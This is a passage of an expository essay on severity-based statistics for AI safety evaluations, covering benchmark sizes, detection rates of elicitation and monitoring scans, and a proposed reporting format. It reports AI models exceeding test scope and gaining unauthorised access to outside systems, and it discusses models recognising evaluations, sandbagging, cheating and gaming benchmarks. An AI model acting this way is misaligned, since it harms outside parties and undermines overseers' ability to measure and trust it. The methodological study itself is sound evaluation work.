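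Kaur separately considers whether a system can produce a harmful output at all. One reproduced example shows that it can, unless the example is a false alarm. Kaur adds that a clean result is almost no evidence of inability "whatever n is", where n is the number of prompts. That claim is too strong. If a system that can produce the output would do so once in 10,000 prompts, a clean result on 30,000 prompts is 20 times as probable from a system that can't produce it as from one that can. In practice, testers seldom know that rate.

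### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites. The suites supplied only their numbers of prompts. Kaur assumed the harm rates and did not use any model's actual results. For five of the suites, a clean result would support these claims:

| Suite | Prompts | SEV(rate ≤ 1%) | SEV(rate ≤ 0.1%) | Lowest upper limit at a severity of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
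| XSTest | 250 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | practically 1 | 0.88 | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight benchmarks have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% at a severity of 0.95, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Kaur therefore considers safety benchmarks adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are worthless.

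Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, the suites' power to detect the difference ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The table is of little use except as a guide to sample sizes. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur acknowledges this and includes both because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of safety claim. But a model could answer every SafetyBench question correctly and still help someone do harm, so the high severities in that row don't apply to the claim that a model won't give such help.

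### When the test would have missed the danger

All these figures are valid only if a dangerous system would fail during the test and the testers would notice. Elicitation means bringing out what a system can do, for example with better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. If the elicitation is weak, a dangerous system can pass, and a result with no observed failures doesn't meet condition S-2.

Suppose the testers want to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, but they detect only one failure in ten, independently for each item. If the true rate were 0.1%, they would see failures in only 0.01% of items. They can make up for this by testing ten times as many items as they would need if they detected every failure.

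It is worse if all the items share the same weakness. Perhaps the prompts use the wrong format, or the system recognises the test. Let d be the probability that the method would work at all on a dangerous system. Then

SEV(rate ≤ p₁) = d × [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ]

and the severity cannot exceed d. The table gives the severity of "at most 0.1%" after a clean result, with an assumed d of 0.6 in the last column:

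| Items | Every failure detected | One failure in ten detected, independently | 60% chance that the method works at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 30,000 | practically 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 1 | practically 1 | 0.60 |

Beyond a few thousand items, the testers in the last column would gain more from trying another method than from adding items. Three methods with unrelated weaknesses, each with a d of 0.6 and plenty of items, would give a severity of 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. Methods that one team designed on the same assumptions would probably share some weaknesses, so the true severity would be lower.

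A small test can expose a problem if the conditions are right. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If none of the 43 runs had shown this behaviour, the test would have ruled out only rates above about 7%. On a sealed network the model could not have reached any outsiders, so runs without failures, however many, would have been weak evidence about what it does with internet access.

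A search for failures can also miss some that occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

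If the scan caught every incident, the rule of three would put the rate of further incidents below 1 in 160 million transcripts. The best available evidence of the scan's detection rate is that it found all four known incidents. A scan that caught only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time, so at a severity of 0.95 this evidence supports only a detection rate above 47%. Even that overstates the support, because all four incidents came from evaluations by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider scan.

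### Measuring the chance of detection

Kaur recommends estimating the chance of detection with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The testers apply the same elicitation to it and record how often they detect the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

A handful of controls is not enough to show with high severity that d is high. If the elicitation works on ten controls out of ten, the testers can claim at a severity of 0.95 only that d is above 0.74. They would need 59 successes out of 59 to claim at the same severity that d is above 0.95. The controls also have to resemble the system under test. If that system performs below its ability when it detects an evaluation and the controls do not, the testers will overestimate d.

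Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to adaptive campaigns, in which an expert adjusts each prompt based on the last answer. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the prompts depend on one another. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against a dangerous system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need a clean result on about 4,400 prompts to provide that much evidence about an elevated rate of 0.1%.

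If the campaign also succeeded against acceptable systems 85% of the time, perhaps because the judge counts harmless answers as successes, the ratio would be only 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Severity handles this case less well. The probability in S-2 is still 0.9, because the campaign would succeed against a dangerous system 90% of the time. Only S-1 reflects the difference, because a failed campaign is unlikely even against an acceptable system and so fits poorly with the claim that the system is safe. But S-1 has no numerical scale, and a report that gave only the 0.9 would make a poor test look like a good one.

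### Missing capabilities and low risk

Developers also claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that there is little risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). One can still ask whether the evidence would probably have looked worse if these claims were false, even though they are not about a failure rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous rating (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic argues in part that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that they may recognise evaluations more often, either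 of which would give a misaligned model a way to pass.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

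This amounts to an informal severity judgement. Anthropic's findings agree with the claim of low risk, as S-1 requires, but METR doubts that they meet S-2, which requires that they would have been different if the risk had been higher. METR can still consistently believe the claim because it had another reason to think it true. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, so it may not last.

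The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR's criticism appeared. A veto is a bigger problem for favourable reviews than for critical ones, because readers never see the critical reviews a company blocks.

In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI systems automating AI research, this time with much more access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations in this area had become saturated, meaning that models scored close to the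 maximum. A saturated test cannot support the claim that a model is below a threshold, because a model far above the threshold would get much the same score.

Evaluators can sometimes test such claims better without calculating anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. It also caught many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect misbehaviour, although a model deliberately hiding its abilities might be more careful about what it wrote.

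Nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of d for misalignment. Doing so would require models known to be misaligned in the ways that matter, including some that conceal it well. Researchers can train models to misbehave, but those may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the models to game them.

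Harms that nobody has thought of are even harder to quantify. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known, predefined risks, while just two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. If no item in an evaluation could reveal a harm, d is zero for that harm and a clean result sets no upper limit on it. Only 34% of the benchmarks stated which risks they left out, so readers of the rest have to work out for themselves which risks a clean result gives no information about.

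## What a severity-based evaluation report would say

NIST and an international network of government AI institutes now tell evaluators to report how uncertain a score is. Deciding whether the score is good enough requires a margin as well as an error bar.

### What evaluators report now

In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalize a result beyond what the benchmark covers.

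Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also quotes NIST's warning that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and testing conditions, and its suggestion that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside averages. Item-level results would help anyone calculating a severity, because an outsider can't measure clustering without them.

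The other guide is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guide recommends reporting results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart), but it does not cover how to interpret them. It also excludes red-team tests and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it would not cover a claim about how often a system leaks customers' data.

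The Network does recommend power analysis for choosing the number of items. That calculation needs a discrepancy to detect, so evaluators who follow the advice will already have picked a number that serves much the same purpose as a margin. They could easily publish it. (The two numbers need not be equal, as Senn showed for clinical trials.)

Developers publish most of their own results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The summaries often state conclusions in words. Anthropic writes in the September 2026 summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the two models "meet or exceed" the cybersecurity performance of an earlier model. A reader would need a margin to test the "meet" part, since no finite evaluation can show that two models perform exactly equally. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment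 properties". The strength of such a clean result depends on whether the tests would have found these properties if they were there.

OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many" flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The severity of claims about this difference depends more on the number of flags than on the number of tasks. If Sol had 20 flags and Astra 10, and the flags were independent, the claim that Astra's rate is lower would have a severity of 0.95, and the claim that it is at least a quarter lower would have a severity of 0.81. With 200 flags and 100, both severities would be above 0.999.

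These documents do include caveats. In Astra's system card, OpenAI discusses how much the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the alignment results can show. But readers still have to work out which conclusions the caveat affects, and by how much.

Some leaderboards publish intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covers one that rates AI systems on 55 tasks in which they build interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 (95% interval 1,246 to 1,297) led Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,176 to 1,232) by 67 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a 67-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the data warrant, at a severity of 0.95, the claim that the lead is at least about 35 points, which means winning about 55% of comparisons. Whether that advantage is worth paying for depends on the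 buyer's margin.

### A precedent from optimisation

*Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) already suggests using severity to compare optimisation algorithms, which are programs that search for the best solution to a problem such as scheduling. It recommends analysing results in three steps: exploring the data with summaries and graphs, running significance tests, and asking whether a significant difference has any practical relevance. Severity belongs to the last step, and the guide recommends it specifically for the "problem of large n".

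Their example compares two algorithms for shortening the average production time on an assembly line. The difference between the algorithms is 10⁻¹⁴, which is statistically significant but far below the precision of the line's timer. The example doesn't include a severity calculation and hardly needs one, because the timer's precision sets a margin. Any claim that the difference is large enough for the timer to register would have a severity of practically zero.

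The guide devotes only two short paragraphs to severity. In them, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues call severity "the actual power attained" after seeing the data, which could mislead because it fits only a test that does not reject the null hypothesis. After a rejection, the severity of the claim that the difference is larger than some value is one minus the attained power.

The guide also describes two ranking methods that include a margin from the start. One treats the algorithms as chess players and lets the user set how close two results must be to count as a draw. Comparing optimisation algorithms is easier than evaluating AI in one respect. Researchers can make runs of an algorithm independent by starting each one from a new random point, whereas AI test items from the same template stay related no matter how often someone runs them.

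### Eight fields

A severity report for an AI evaluation could have eight fields. This format is a proposal, and most of its parts are already familiar.

1. The claim, and the population of items or requests that it covers.
2. The margin, with the reason for it, who set it and when.
3. The number of test items and the effective sample size.
4. The observed result, as a count as well as a percentage.
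5. The severity of claims at three or four discrepancies, including the margin.
6. Claims that a reader might infer but that the data do not warrant.
7. The assumptions that the testers checked, and those they did not.
8. A bound on systematic error, or a statement that they have none.

The first field matters because, as NIST observes, many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". A score can support a claim about the exact test items or about similar ones, and the severity differs between the two claims. NIST has since built this distinction into its statistical guidance.

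The third field should count only the items behind the final score. The Network advises evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on separate data, and suggests as a starting point that 70–80% of the items go to tuning and 20–30% to the reported evaluation. A benchmark of 1,000 items would then supply only 200 to 300 for the result, and the standard error would be about twice as large as the full size suggests. (Very large sets don't need to give up such a big share.)

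For the last field, testers can sometimes recalculate the score under another defensible rule. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model often refused tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, so the company used two other Claude models as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks used a fallback. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. The binomial standard error is only about 2.6 points, so an interval around either score would poorly reflect how much the score depends on the scoring rule.

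### The running example written out

Suppose the running example's 100,000 items come from 2,000 templates with 50 items each, and ρ is 0.1. Suppose also that an AI model graded the answers, and that people re-marked 3,000 of those it had passed. The testers could then write:

> This evaluation estimates how often the system fails on requests like those in its 2,000 templates, and does not cover other kinds of request. The target is a failure rate of 2.0%. Before the test, the department that will use the system decided that 2.5% would be too high, because its complaints team could not correct that many failures by hand. The testers sent 100,000 requests, 50 from each template, and the system failed 2,100 times, or 2.1% of the time. Requests from the same template tend to have the same outcome, so the test is about as informative as 16,900 unrelated requests. The result is very strong evidence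 that the true failure rate is below 2.5%, because at that rate a test like this would show more than 2,100 failures over 999 times in 1,000. It is good evidence that the rate is no more than 2.3%, at which this would happen 96 times in 100, and weaker evidence that the rate is no more than 2.2%, at which it would happen 81 times in 100. The result does not show whether the system meets its 2.0% target, because a system exactly on target would do at least this badly about 18 times in 100. The testers measured how alike the results from each template were, and allowed for it, but did not check whether users will send the same mix of requests or whether the system can tell that it is being tested. People re-marked 3,000 randomly chosen answers that the AI grader had passed, and found no failures. If the grader had missed 100 failures in the whole test, this check would have found at least one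 about 96 times in 100, and even 100 extra failures would leave strong evidence that the rate is below 2.5%. Nobody re-marked the 2,100 answers graded as failures, so the true number could also be lower.

These paragraphs follow the eight fields in order and never use the word "severity". The claims "at most 2.5%", "at most 2.3%" and "at most 2.2%" have severities of 0.9996, 0.96 and 0.81, but the report describes them in terms of the results a worse system would have produced. A department head can act on the fifth paragraph without knowing any statistics.

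The report also omits the result of the significance test. That result depends on whether the items are independent, which doesn't affect the department's decision because the failure rate is below 2.5% either way.

The two extra checks are worth including. Adding 100 missed failures to the count lowers the severity of "at most 2.5%" from 0.9996 to 0.99, and adding about 200 would lower it to 0.95. The unchecked mix of requests is a bigger worry, because the report gives no bound on how much harder the real requests might be.

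### A published gap of 0.46 points

The format also works for comparisons between models. On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 percentage points apart, and Kotawala reports a p-value of 0.049 from the usual test. For a two-sided test, this p-value corresponds to a gap of 1.97 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.46/1.97, or about 0.23 points. If the 10,042 questions are independent, the severities are:

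| Claim about the true lead | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.98 |
| Above 0.25 points | 0.82 |
| Above 0.5 points | 0.43 |
| At most 0.75 points | 0.89 |
| At most 1 point | 0.99 |

The published figures also imply that the models disagreed on about 546 questions, with the leader right on 296 of them and the other model right on 250. A full report might read:

> The claim is about questions like those in HellaSwag, under the leaderboard's test conditions, and not about common sense in general. The leaderboard has no stated margin for this comparison, so this report uses a lead of one percentage point as an example of a difference that might matter. Both models answered the same 10,042 questions, though the effective sample size is unknown and may be smaller. One model scored 0.46 points higher, and it was right on 296 of the roughly 546 questions that only one model got right. If the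 models were equally good, the leader would do this well by luck about 2 times in 100. If its true lead were one point, it would have shown a bigger lead than this about 99 times in 100. The result does not show a lead of half a point or more, or that either model is better at other tasks. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that neither model had seen them in training. Neither assumption was checked, and there is no bound on systematic error.

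A reader who sees only "p = 0.049" would conclude that one model is significantly better, but the exact test gives p = 0.054, which is not significant. The severity of "some lead" is nearly the same under both tests, at 0.976 and 0.973. Kotawala adds that a 95% interval from resampling the questions contains zero, which is unsurprising this close to the threshold.

By Kotawala's measure, HellaSwag has only about half the questions it needs to resolve this gap. By severity, whether it needs more depends on how small a lead matters to the reader. A buyer who doesn't care about leads below one point needs no more questions, because the existing ones already rule out a larger lead fairly well, but someone who has to know which model is ahead, however small the lead, does need more.

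Both conclusions are weaker than those in the running example. A design effect of 1.5 would lower the severity of "some lead" below 0.95, and one of 2.0 would do the same for "at most one point". Kotawala gives no clustered result for this leaderboard, but found a median design effect of 1.88 on MMLU-Pro, which would give severities of 0.92 for "some lead" and 0.95 for "at most one point".

### Who sets the margin

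A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always pass. In the grouped version of the running example, any margin above 0.29 points gives the claim "within the margin" a severity of at least 0.95. If the system had failed 3.0% of the time, a margin of 1.3 points would have been enough.

All of those severities would be calculated correctly. If a team changes its margin, the severity of "at most 2.5%" stays the same, and only the claim that the team presents as important changes. The severity calculation therefore does not protect against a margin chosen to suit the result. Readers have to check when the team set the margin and whether the team's reason for it would have persuaded them before the result was known.

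Preregistration is the obvious safeguard. The Network calls it best practice and describes it as approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before the evaluators start setting up the model. The eight fields suit this well because evaluators could fill in the claim and the margin beforehand, choose the discrepancies, and leave blanks for the numbers. If the margin in the finished report was different, a buyer could ask why it had changed.

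The right margin depends on how people will use the system. Princeton University researchers point out that an AI agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person works alongside it but not when it acts alone. A developer that sells one model for both purposes can't choose a single margin for all its customers. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a method for tailoring assessments to an organisation's objectives, which could include a margin.

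The Princeton researchers also note that some failures are harmless, such as an answer in the wrong format, while others are catastrophic, such as a deleted production database. A single failure rate counts both the same way, so serious failures need a separate count and margin. Suppose five of the running example's 2,100 failures were catastrophic. They would make up 0.005 percentage points of the 2.1%, and no margin on the overall rate would reveal them. If the items are independent, five catastrophic failures in 100,000 items rule out only rates of such failures above about 1 in 9,500, at a severity of 0.95.

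The people who would bear the consequences of failures have the best claim to set the margin, whether they are a buyer, a regulator acting for the public, or a hospital with patients to protect. Developers can't consult all of them, but they can publish the count, the effective sample size and severities at several discrepancies. A buyer who can tolerate a departure of only 0.2 points would then find a severity of 0.81 in the running example's report and could ask for more testing. A regulator might prefer one fixed margin for each kind of harm, because it would make reports comparable and leave less room for argument. But a fixed margin would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

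### What readers will make of 0.95

Many readers will mistake a severity of 0.95 for a 95% probability that the claim is true. The two numbers often agree when there is no other information, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

A regulator who receives many reports could be misled even if every report it accepts has high severity. Suppose 100 developers each submit a system, and the regulator accepts a system if its report supports a failure rate of 2.5% or less with a severity of at least 0.95. Ten systems have failure rates far below that limit, and ninety have rates just above it. All ten good systems pass, but so do about 5% of the others (four or five systems). Roughly three in ten of the accepted systems are therefore over the limit.

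This matters more as evaluation results reach people without statistical training. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observes that results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asks NIST to take such readers into account. A sentence like "if the true rate were 2.5%, a test like this would show more failures" is longer than "0.95" but harder to mistake for the probability that the claim is true. Some readers will still make that mistake, as they do with p-values.

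The risk of making at least one false claim grows with the number of claims in a report. Consider a system card with 50 claims, each at a severity of 0.95. In the worst case, the true value always lies just beyond the limit claimed, and a careful team has a 92% chance of making at least one false claim if the results are independent. The team can't rule out this case in advance, but requiring a severity of 0.999 for each claim keeps the chance below 5%.

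The stricter requirement makes little difference in a large evaluation. In the grouped version of the running example, the smallest supported upper limit would rise from 2.29% to 2.47%, which is still within the margin. In a small evaluation, the requirement could leave hardly any useful claims.

It is harder to correct for picking out one comparison because it looks interesting. HellaSwag's 0.46-point gap was the only one of the seven closest gaps in Kotawala's first set to reach significance under the usual test. If all seven pairs were tied and their results were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that none had a p-value as low as 0.049. Someone who singled out the pair for its p-value should therefore give "some lead" a severity of about 0.70 instead of 0.98.

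To prevent this, a report has to state how many comparisons were made, including those that found no significant difference. Kotawala fixes the set of comparisons before looking at the p-values, using either pairs of models with neighbouring ranks or all pairs. This is harder for leaderboards that grow, because each new model adds comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a test that stays valid under continuous monitoring needs about 2.15 times as many questions. One pair with a p-value of 0.00006 no longer met the target under that test.

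### An interval and a margin

The simplest alternative to the long report is a single sentence: "The true failure rate is between 1.9% and 2.3% (90% confidence interval, allowing for related items), and the department's limit is 2.5%." It leads to the same decision, and most readers would understand it faster.

The severities add little to that sentence because they come from the same calculation as the confidence bounds. A buyer with a stricter limit of 2.2% can already see that the interval extends past it. From the table, this buyer would also learn that the severity of "at most 2.2%" is 0.81. That helps in judging how much more testing to ask for, but a second interval at a lower confidence level would help almost as much.

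The other fields add more, because an interval covers only sampling error. Under the severity principle, a lenient grader or a system that recognises the test weakens the evidence just as a small sample does, so testers have a reason to report those risks alongside the numbers. They could add the same paragraphs to a report that uses an interval, though, and the paragraph on unchecked assumptions is more useful to a reader than the severity table.

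A team with little space could therefore publish the interval, the dated margin and the last three fields, and put the severity table in an appendix for readers who use a different margin.
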